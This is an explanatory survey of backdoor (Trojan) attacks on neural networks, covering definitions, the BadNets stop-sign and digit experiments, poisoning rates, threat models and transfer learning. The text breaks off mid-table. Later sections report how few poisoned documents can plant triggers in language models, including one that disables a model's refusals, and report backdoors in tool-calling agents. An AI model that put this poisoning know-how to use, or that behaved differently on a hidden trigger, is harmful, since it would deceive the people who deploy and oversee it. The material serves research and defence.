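# Backdoor (Trojan) attacks on neural network classifiers: threat models, triggers, attack goals and measurement

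## What is a backdoor in a neural network?

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the most studied case, the network is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary inputs correctly, so it looks sound when tested, but it gives a label the attacker chose when the trigger is present. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of reading glasses or a short burst of noise in a recording. Researchers have built backdoors into systems that handle sound, text and malware, though most published attacks target computer vision, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

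A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the known labels on a collection of examples, the training set. The developer then runs the trained network on a test or validation set, which contains labelled examples not used in training. The share it gets right is its accuracy. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), an early study on which most later attacks build, describes a customer who pays an outside party to train a network and accepts the result only if its accuracy on the customer's own validation set reaches a target, a*.

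### The definition

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to an input x, and y for the true label. Let G(x) be the trigger function, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger in it. Let S(y) be the label map, which gives the label the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true class is y. The model f contains a backdoor when two conditions hold together:

Accuracy condition: Pr[ f(x) = y ] ≥ a*

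Trigger condition: Pr[ f(G(x)) = S(y) ] ≥ 1 − ε, with ε small

Both probabilities are taken over the ordinary inputs the model will receive in use. If the attacker wants every triggered image to be classified as class 7, then S(y) = 7 for all y. For an attacker who cares only about stop signs, S needs a value only for "stop", and the trigger condition covers only stop signs.

Each condition has its own measurement:

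- Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the backdoored model labels correctly.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the label the attacker intended, a figure that depends somewhat on which inputs the experimenter counts.

The symbols G and S come from *Backdoor Learning*, a 2020 survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues. The survey states the same pair as errors for the attacker to minimise: the chance that f(x) differs from y, and the chance that f(G(x)) differs from S(y). An attacker who trains the model in effect minimises a weighted sum of the two. The untouched training examples supply the first error, and the poisoned samples (the examples the attacker has altered or added) supply the second.

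Definitions in the literature share this core but differ in some details, including the standard for accuracy. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) requires the backdoored model's accuracy to be within a small margin of a clean model's, where a clean model is the same kind of network trained without the backdoor. A researcher can check this by training both. The customer in the BadNets scenario has only the target accuracy a*, and if a* is low enough, a backdoored model can lose several points of accuracy and still pass.

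There is no fixed attack success rate (ASR) at which a model counts as backdoored. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) require a "high" probability of success, for example above 90%. Gu and colleagues also require the backdoored model to classify triggered inputs differently from an honestly trained one. Without this requirement, a sticker that confused every network would count as a backdoor. Their definition is also broader because it includes untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do.

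Definitions also differ on whether the trigger has to be small. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes a limit on the distance between x and its triggered version in its definition of a trigger. Li and colleagues treat detectability as a separate, optional term and give it zero weight when they describe BadNets, whose triggers are visible. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) likewise defines the attack by a trigger-insertion function and a target label, and leaves stealth to the design of particular triggers. The looser definition seems better, because a bright sticker can still work if nobody who sees it knows what it does.

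### One stop sign, from training set to road

The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues illustrates all the parts of a backdoor. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and a standard object-detection network, whose architecture they did not change.

The attacker copies a training photograph, x, of a stop sign and pastes a yellow square near the bottom of the sign in the copy, scaling the square so that it looks about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The attacker labels this altered copy, G(x), as S(stop), which is "speed limit", and adds it to the training set. The original photograph stays in the training set with its correct label. The attacker repeats this for other stop signs.

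The network now trains on both versions. The red octagon appears in both, and only the yellow square distinguishes a photograph from its poisoned copy. To fit both labels, the network therefore has to learn to classify stop signs as "stop" and stop signs with a yellow square as "speed limit". The attacker doesn't have to program this rule, because ordinary training finds weights that implement it.

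On clean test images, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained one. It classified 90.3% of stop-sign test images with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one sign, so it shows that a physical sticker can work but doesn't measure how often.

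The yellow square sticker lowered accuracy even in the network without a backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%. When Gu and colleagues trained another network to give signs with the sticker a random wrong label, its accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. The backdoor therefore accounts for a further drop of 80.7 percentage points.

The averages also hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square as trigger and to 76.3% with a small picture of a bomb. A customer who compared each class with an honestly trained baseline would have noticed a problem, but not its cause, and the customer in this scenario has no such baseline. NIST also uses the example of a stop sign and a sticky note to introduce TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting Trojans.

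### Why a good validation score cannot rule out a backdoor

A validation score estimates the left-hand side of the accuracy condition using only the model's predictions on the validation images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the score does not constrain f(G(x)). A clean model and a backdoored one could make identical predictions on every validation image and still disagree on every triggered image.

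Collecting more validation data does not help much in finding a backdoor. Suppose one ordinary road photograph in a million contained something that sets off the backdoor. A validation set of 10,000 photographs would have about a 1% chance of including one. If it did, that photograph would add a single error to the thousand or so that a classifier with 90% accuracy already makes on a set of that size. TrojAI's documentation lists rarity as a requirement for an effective trigger, which must not appear in test data or in normal operation. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they had picked for the trigger was dark in all the ordinary images.

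The attacker does not need to see the customer's validation set either, because training the model on ordinary data of the same kind is enough for it to do well on that set.

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) describe a buyer who knows the distribution of legitimate inputs and can draw test data only from it, while the attacker draws the trigger from a different distribution unknown to the buyer. They add that neural networks are approximate by nature, so an occasional mistake is not evidence of malice, and that the buyer has no "golden" copy, the kind of trusted reference that engineers can compare with a suspect microchip.

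The backdoor goes undetected in testing only if the trigger is absent from the test data. A buyer who knew the pattern could paste it onto a hundred images and expose the backdoor in minutes. Reading the weights is not much of a substitute. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an analyst can learn at least something from a suspicious program by reading its code, whereas a network is a set of matrices whose meaning is implicit.

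### How backdoors differ from other attacks

Stickers on a road sign can also fool a classifier that has no backdoor. The NIST taxonomy describes an attack in which researchers placed black and white stickers on signs so that an honestly trained network misread them. The altered signs are adversarial examples. To make one, the attacker takes a trained model f and searches for a change Δ to an input x such that f(x + Δ) differs from f(x). The change is usually specific to that input. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes the two attacks by timing, because adversarial examples are made after training and leave the model's parameters unchanged. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), both attacks add a feature to the input that the model treats as evidence for a class, but a backdoor attacker puts that feature into the model instead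 of having to find one already there.

Universal adversarial patches are harder to distinguish from backdoor triggers because they behave much like them. Such a patch is a single pattern, computed from a clean model, that causes errors on many different images. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a "ghost" backdoor. They distinguish the two because a trigger is arbitrary while a patch depends on the model, and because triggers usually succeed far more often. However, the difference in success rates is one of degree, and some triggers also depend on the model. Liu, Ma and colleagues, who plant their backdoor by retraining an existing network, first compute the trigger from that network because arbitrary logos worked poorly for them.

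The model's history best distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a universal adversarial patch. A universal patch exploits a weakness left by honest training, while a trigger should have little effect on a network that nobody has tampered with. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) offers a different test, that one trigger can work on any model poisoned with it. But NIST notes that universal perturbations also transfer between network architectures, so transfer alone does not separate the two.

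Data poisoning, the corruption of a training set, is often confused with backdoor attacks because it is the most common way to plant a backdoor. But poisoning can serve other ends. Availability poisoning aims to reduce a model's overall performance, for instance by training it on many wrong labels. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. Gu and colleagues likewise object that an ordinary validation set would have exposed an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time.

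Targeted poisoning is closer to a backdoor because it preserves overall accuracy. The attacker wants one specific input x′ to receive a wrong label y′. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer for one particular image, from a backdoor, which changes it for any image with the patch applied. But a backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger into the input when the model is running, while targeted poisoning only requires the chosen image to appear, unaltered.

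A software backdoor is malicious code that someone wrote into a program, such as a login routine that accepts a secret password. A neural backdoor closely resembles a software one, but in a typical backdoored network the surrounding code is ordinary and the hidden behaviour is in the learned weights.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker alters | What the attack needs at test time |
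|---|---|---|---|
| Neural backdoor | Usually during data collection or training, then again at test time | Training data, training process or weights | An input that carries the trigger |
| Adversarial example | After training | One input; the model stays the same | A perturbation, usually computed for that input |
| Universal adversarial patch | After training | Many inputs, with one pattern; the model stays the same | The patch on the input |
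| Availability poisoning | Before or during training | Usually training data | Nothing; ordinary inputs fail |
| Targeted poisoning | Before or during training | Usually training data | The chosen input, unaltered |
| Software backdoor | When someone writes or modifies the program | Program code | The secret input, such as a password |

### Where the names came from

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security. Chen and colleagues first define the traditional kind, code that lets an attacker in with a password of his choosing while the system behaves normally for everyone else. They then extend the idea to face recognition, where a particular pair of reading glasses serves as the password. The system recognises anyone wearing them as the target person, and a different pair has no effect. Their paper and BadNets both appeared in 2017. NIST credits BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning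 attack, with Chen and colleagues working concurrently.

"Trojan" is the older term in this setting, but its meaning has shifted. Geigel (2013) used "neural network Trojan" for a network whose weights encode a malicious payload, which the modified software would interpret when given a specific input. This is closer to hiding malware in a network than to making a classifier mislabel an image. Liu, Xie and Srivastava took the term from hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuit changes that stay inactive for the vast majority of inputs. The phrase "trojan trigger" comes from Liu, Ma and colleagues, who first issued their work as a Purdue University technical report in 2017.

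"Backdoor" and "Trojan" now mean the same thing. Li and colleagues treat them as synonyms and prefer "backdoor" because it is more common. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind TrojAI, describes Trojan attacks as "also called backdoor attacks".

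## How does a network learn a backdoor, and how little poisoned data is enough?

The simplest way to plant a backdoor, used in the stop-sign attack, is to change some of the training examples without changing the training algorithm.

### Training on a mixed dataset

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a plain version of the procedure, for an attacker who wants every triggered image to receive one target label:

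1. Select 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random, skipping those that already belong to the target class.
2. Add the trigger to each one, in this case a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner.
3. Change the label of each altered image to the target label.
4. Train the network on the altered and unaltered images together, in the usual way.

Gu and colleagues keep the original of each image they poison, while *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger designs, replaces each selected image with its triggered version, so the training set stays the same size. After replacement, the training set still contains other clean images of the same class.

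Training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the label listed for an example. Write θ for the network's weights, f_θ(x) for the class probabilities it computes from x, and ℓ for the loss on one example. With G as the trigger function and S as the label map, as before, the total is

L(θ) = Σ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) + Σ ℓ( f_θ(G(x)), S(y) )

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the images the attacker poisoned. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) likewise describes the training set as the union of a benign part and a poisoned part. The algorithm has no record of which examples are poisoned, and it reduces the total of both sums.

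Both sums can be small at once because x and G(x) are different inputs, so a function that returns y for ordinary images and S(y) for triggered ones fits the whole training set.

Gu and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier as three networks, one that classifies the image correctly, one that gives the attacker's labels, and one that checks for the trigger and decides which answer to use. The attacker can't build this because the customer has fixed the architecture, so the attack works only if the weights of a single network can do all three jobs.

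A network has to learn little extra to assign triggered images to a single target class. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose one unit outputs zero on ordinary images and a large number when the trigger is present, and a large positive weight connects that unit to the target class's score. The unit then leaves the scores of ordinary images unchanged but raises the target class's score on triggered images enough to make it the highest.

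The loss is also why a small number of poisoned samples can matter. A common choice of ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the listed label. If a partly trained digit classifier gives a clean 7 a 99% probability of being a 7, the loss on that image is about 0.01. If the attacker adds the trigger to another 7 and labels it 8, but the trigger doesn't yet affect the output and the network gives "8" a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9, as much as nearly 700 clean images contribute. The network could reduce this loss by memorising each poisoned image separately, but learning to respond to the trigger reduces it on all of them together.

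### The BadNets digit study

Gu and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. They call it a toy problem, but it let them run many attacks and look inside the resulting networks.

Their network, a standard one for the task, had two convolutional layers, which slide filters across the image and record how strongly each spot matches each filter. The first layer had 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels and the second had 32. An averaging step after each convolutional layer shrank the result, a layer of 512 units combined it, and a final layer gave a probability for each of the ten digits. Trained without poisoned data, the network reached 99.5% accuracy.

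The study tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place, and poisoned the training set as it had for the traffic signs. In some attacks, training converged only after the step size or the number of images per update was changed. A malicious training company could make such changes, but someone who only contributes data could not, so the study does not show that poisoned data alone would have been enough in every case.

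In the single-target attacks, triggered images of one digit i receive the label of another digit j. Gu and colleagues ran all 90 combinations with the single-pixel trigger. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, with the highest rate in the attack that turned 1s into 5s. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some attacks it was 0.05 points lower.

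The all-to-all attack makes the network label each triggered digit as the next one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4. This is harder to learn than giving a fixed answer whenever the pixel appears, because the network still has to recognize the digit. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, the latter slightly below the honestly trained network's 0.50%. Triggered 9s had the highest error, at 0.99%, and 9s were also the hardest digit for the honestly trained network. This suggests that many of the remaining failures came from misreading the digit rather than missing the trigger.

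Gu and colleagues then plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks. For both triggers, some filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They judged this by eye and did not remove the filters to see whether the backdoor disappeared.

In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present. They suggest that the network may have to build its detector over several layers because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles in road photographs. They also have some causal evidence that these neurons contribute to the backdoor. When they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 and then retrained part of the network on Swedish signs, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean signs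 also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were probably not used for the trigger alone.

In the study, as the share of poisoned images rose, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, or roughly 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and later experiments succeeded with far fewer.

### Why the trigger is easy to learn

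Handwritten 7s vary in slant, thickness and size, and some have a bar through the middle. The trigger pixel always has the same brightness and position, so a single small filter can detect it.

If an attack has one target label and no clean image contains the trigger, the trigger also predicts the label perfectly, because every training image that contains it has that label. The shape of the digit suggests a different label from the assigned one in every poisoned sample. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger alone does not determine the label, but it always means that the label is one higher than the digit.

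A constant trigger is easier to learn from very few examples, but a varied one lets the model learn something more general if there are enough examples. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* compares patches that always appear in the upper-left corner with patches at random positions, in a model that learns to match images with captions. It scores each backdoor by how much more alike the model's internal representations of two images become when both carry the patch. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, the fixed patch scored 2.5 and the random one close to zero. Above about 300 poisoned images, random placement gave the stronger attack, which also worked wherever the patch appeared at test time.

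### How early the backdoor appears

Several researchers have reported that networks fit poisoned samples sooner than clean ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they tracked the training loss of clean and poisoned samples separately for three attacks. BadNets adds a patch, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern.

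In most cases the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. It fell even faster when the poisoning rate was higher or the trigger was stronger. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network learns the simple mapping from trigger to target class before it learns the harder mapping from objects to their classes.

The exception was BadNets, which most people would expect to be the easiest attack. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the finished model had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is data augmentation, the random changes that training software makes to images so that the network doesn't depend on exact positions. These changes could easily disrupt BadNets's tiny patch, while a pattern spread over the whole image would mostly survive.

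To explain the usual speed advantage, they compared the gradients of poisoned and clean samples. A sample's gradient gives the direction and size of the change it would make to each weight. For the Blended attack, the gradients of poisoned samples pointed in much more similar directions than those of clean samples, especially early in training. This makes sense, because the poisoned samples all push the network towards one class, while the clean ones push it towards ten. The poisoned gradients were also larger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, the poisoned samples were so few that their combined push was weak.

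Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network "forgot" a sample, meaning it classified the sample as labelled after one pass through the data but not after the next. At low poisoning rates and with faint triggers, the network forgot poisoned samples more often than clean ones. When both the rate and the trigger strength were high enough, it forgot poisoned samples less often than clean ones.

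Results from one of the defences they tested show that how quickly a network learns a backdoor can depend sharply on the poisoning rate. The defence collects samples whose loss drops unusually early, on the assumption that these are poisoned. Against an attack that leaves the labels correct, it collected 500 samples. None of them was poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, and all of them were at 10%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, also studied CIFAR-10, with a BadNets patch on 10% of the images. They estimated how much information about the input the network's last hidden layer retained during training. The estimate was higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, and it stayed higher. They interpret this to mean that the network learns the trigger quickly as a shortcut but continues to encode the original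 object.

Liu and colleagues describe the patch as quick to learn, while Wu and colleagues found it slow. They measured different things, and a layer can contain information about a trigger before the network's predictions depend on it. The claim that backdoors appear early is fair for strong, image-wide triggers at moderate poisoning rates, but it doesn't always hold.

### From rates to counts

Papers on image classifiers usually report the poisoning rate rather than the number of images an attacker has to produce. The table converts rates to image counts for four common datasets, using the training-set sizes that Wu and colleagues list. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals.

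| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (50,000 images) | GTSRB (39,209) | Tiny ImageNet (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.3% | 150 | 118 | 300 |
| 1% | 500 | 392 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,960 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 3,921 | 10,000 |

Even a modest poisoning rate can leave the target class with more poisoned images than genuine ones. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. An attacker who poisons 5% of the training set and relabels those 2,500 images to one target class gives that class about five poisoned images for every genuine one. At the same rate in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, genuine images would still outnumber the poisoned ones by two to one.

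Papers also define the poisoning rate differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) defines "poison-rate" as the percentage of the target class's images that poisoned samples replace, and uses a separate term for the share of the whole training set. With ten classes of equal size, a poison-rate of 10% is only 1% of the training set. Liu and colleagues poison 10% of every class (5,000 images) for BadNets, but 10% of the target class alone (500 images) for attacks with correct labels. The rate also depends, to a lesser extent, on whether the attacker replaces images or adds poisoned copies. Adding 2,500 copies to CIFAR-10 poisons 4.8% of the enlarged set, while replacing 2,500 images poisons 5% of the original set.

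*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports an attack success rate of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images and a BadNets trigger. The rate was 93.6% with 100 images, 96.7% with 250 and 98.4% with 500, so using ten times as many poisoned images raised it by less than seven percentage points. In face recognition, Chen and colleagues reported successful attacks with as few as 5 or 50 poisoned samples, depending on the kind of trigger.

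In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker chose 50 images that a clean model was unsure about, close to the boundary between classes. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images matters at a 1% poisoning rate but makes little difference at 10%. They didn't find a method that reliably beat random selection, and they note that repeated attacks with random selection can give quite different results. A single success rate from an attack with very few poisoned images should therefore be read with some caution.

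### Does the count or the share matter?

We can't tell from these figures whether 50 images would still be enough if CIFAR-10 were a hundred times larger. They might be too few, because adding clean data reduces the poisoned samples' share of the dataset and so their weight in the average loss. But if training makes a fixed number of passes through the data, it still uses each poisoned sample the same number of times. The additional clean images also don't contain the trigger, so they do little directly to weaken the network's response to it.

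To separate the two, an experimenter has to fix the number of poisoned samples and vary the amount of clean data. The largest experiment of this kind used language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and larger ones trained on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

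Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

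The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was about as strong in the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. It also became effective at similar stages of training across model sizes, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

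In that experiment the larger datasets went with larger models, which might learn more from each example and so make up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues partly controlled for this by training the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and they found the same result. They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on.

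Packing many poisoned samples into the same update made each one less effective, which suggests that the number of separate updates containing poison is what matters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed.

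However, the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data, and whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training given to commercial models. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher number for a different task. It uses fine-tuning to plant backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model that can call software tools, and counts a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate is at least 90%. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, and success became common only from about 1,000.

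*SilentCall* still supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when poison made up almost half of the data, and grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed. The model also needed clean examples to learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present, so an attacker who adds too much poison risks a model that misbehaves all the time.

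### Is there comparable evidence for image classifiers?

The closest equivalent for images to the language-model study is an experiment published four years earlier in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. With 300 poisoned images, the strength of the backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million images and the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor kept its strength until the dataset reached about a million images, then weakened at 2 and 3 million. This suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share as long as the number is comfortably above some minimum, and that this minimum rises slowly with the size of the dataset.

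These models learned from captions rather than a fixed list of labels, and the experiment measured the similarity of internal representations, which is related to attack success but not interchangeable with it. In a separate test with 300 poisoned images among 3 million, about half of the attacks succeeded when the model was used as a classifier. Learning the backdoor also depended on model size. A model with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

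There is less evidence for ordinary supervised classifiers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the share of poisoned examples at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned examples grew with it. They tested two backdoor attacks that leave the labels correct and two targeted poisoning attacks that need no trigger. Success changed considerably with dataset size but in no consistent direction. They conclude that a percentage is not enough to describe an attacker's budget, which seems right. But because they changed the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data together, their results can't show that the number alone is sufficient. A direct test would fix the number of relabelled, patched images and add clean data to an ordinary classifier's training set, but none of these studies does this.

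Their benchmark also shows that the number of poisoned images means little without a description of the attack. It allows 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, limits how much each image may change, and trains the network from scratch. Under these conditions, the two backdoor attacks succeeded in 1.0% and 2.7% of trials. The attack with relabelled images and a visible patch reached 98.4% with the same number of poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

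## Who could plant a backdoor, and what would they have to control?

In every attack described so far, the attacker had some access to the training images, the training run or the finished weights. A threat model for a backdoor must specify what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what the victim can still inspect.

An attacker might change the training data, the labels, the training code or the model's weights. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these as a separate capability, along with control of the inputs at test time. It describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

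Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Many attacks fall between the two, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A simple patch attack needs very little knowledge, because anyone can choose a patch, such as a yellow square, without having seen the network. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with this little knowledge, who can only add samples to the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues compute their trigger from the network, so their attacker needs the weights.

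The victim's access varies too. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish victims who can examine the training data from those who have only the model, and victims who can read the weights from those who can only send queries. The customer in the BadNets scenario has the weights and a validation set, but checks only whether the model's accuracy on that set reaches a target, a*. Gu and colleagues suggest that this target might come from the customer's experience, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract with the trainer. Meeting a target from any of these sources would not show how the model treats triggered inputs.

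### Taking data, training or a finished model from someone else

Li and colleagues describe three scenarios, which differ in what the victim gets from a third party. The table shows who can change each part of the system. The inference pipeline is the set of steps an input passes through when the model is in use, including any processing before the network.

| What the third party supplies | Training data | Training procedure | Model | Inference pipeline |
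|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Attacker and victim | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| A training platform | Attacker | Attacker | Victim | Victim |
| A trained model | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker, and partly the victim | Victim |

With a third-party dataset, the attacker's control ends when the victim downloads the data. The victim can then clean the dataset, choose the network and decide how to train it.

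A victim who uses a third-party platform uploads a clean dataset, a network structure and a training schedule. The platform can secretly change the data and the schedule. Li and colleagues assume that it can't change the structure, because the victim would notice. The victim gets the trained model back and can still modify it, for example by training it further on a small set of trusted images.

With a third-party model, the attacker controls everything up to delivery. The victim can then alter the weights if they receive the model's files, but not if they can use the model only through an online interface. In both cases, the victim can process images before sending them to the model.

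An attack that needs only data access works in all three scenarios, because whoever runs the training also decides what data to use. A malicious platform can replace the customer's dataset with a poisoned copy and follow the customer's training schedule exactly. A malicious model supplier can also train on poisoned data before publishing the model. Both have an advantage over someone who only supplies data, because they can measure the attack success rate before delivery and retrain if it is too low.

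A data supplier can't carry out every attack available to someone who controls training. Some of the BadNets digit attacks needed changes to the training settings, and attacks that optimise the trigger during training need control of the training run. A victim can use checks that need only the finished model in every scenario, but can clean the training data only if they have it.

The table simplifies by treating control of the dataset as a single power, though an attacker may be able to change images but not their labels. The assumption about the network's structure is also open to question. Vassilev and colleagues describe "architectural" backdoors, in which the attacker modifies the structure itself, and consider them applicable when a customer outsources training. The customer will notice the change only if someone compares the returned network with the design they sent.

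The scenarios can also occur together. For example, an honest company might train a model on data that someone else has poisoned, then publish the model. The attacker had access only to the data, but people who download the model are in the weakest position in the table because they can't examine the training set.

### Routes that the table leaves out

In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send weight updates to a server, which combines them into one model. An attacker must control at least one participant and be able to send the server a crafted update. Abbasi and colleagues report that a single malicious participant can plant a backdoor, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, most such backdoors disappear from the model unless the compromised participants take part regularly. Attacks that aim to reduce the model's overall accuracy usually require control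 of a large percentage of participants.

An attacker who can change the training program, or a library it uses, can also plant a backdoor. Many of these libraries are open source. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes an attack that changes the code that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the victim's data or the finished model.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly, but needs write access to wherever the victim stores them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a backdoor that Microsoft researchers planted this way, without any retraining. A stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide that access, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too. The demonstration used AI agents (language models that can run commands) rather than classifiers.

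A hardware backdoor usually requires a position in the chip supply chain. In one attack on image classifiers, developed by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida, the attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture and must also know the model's weights and layout. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every triggered image on all four test datasets. Because part of the backdoor is in the chip, testing the model on other hardware doesn't test the whole system. Other attacks flip individual bits in the memory that holds the weights, so the attacker must be able to disturb the memory of the machine running the model.

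### Does a backdoor survive retraining?

People who download a model often adapt it to a new task. In transfer learning, they keep part of the trained network and retrain the rest, which takes far less data and computing time than training from scratch. A supplier who wants to attack such a user needs a backdoor that survives the retraining.

Gu and colleagues tested this with their traffic-sign network. An attacker trains a backdoored model on US signs and uploads it to a public repository. A user downloads it and adapts it to Swedish signs, using only clean images. The user enlarges the final layer from the three US classes to the five Swedish ones, retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch and leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. For comparison, Gu and colleagues adapted a US network without a backdoor in the same way.

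The attacker's goal is weaker here than in the stop-sign attack. It has no target label, which makes sense because the attacker may not know what classes the user's network will have. The attack succeeds if the Swedish network is accurate on clean signs but makes many more mistakes on signs with the trigger. The figures below are accuracies on triggered signs, not attack success rates, so lower is better for the attacker. Before the user retrained the network, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of its trigger-responsive neurons by a factor k.

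| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
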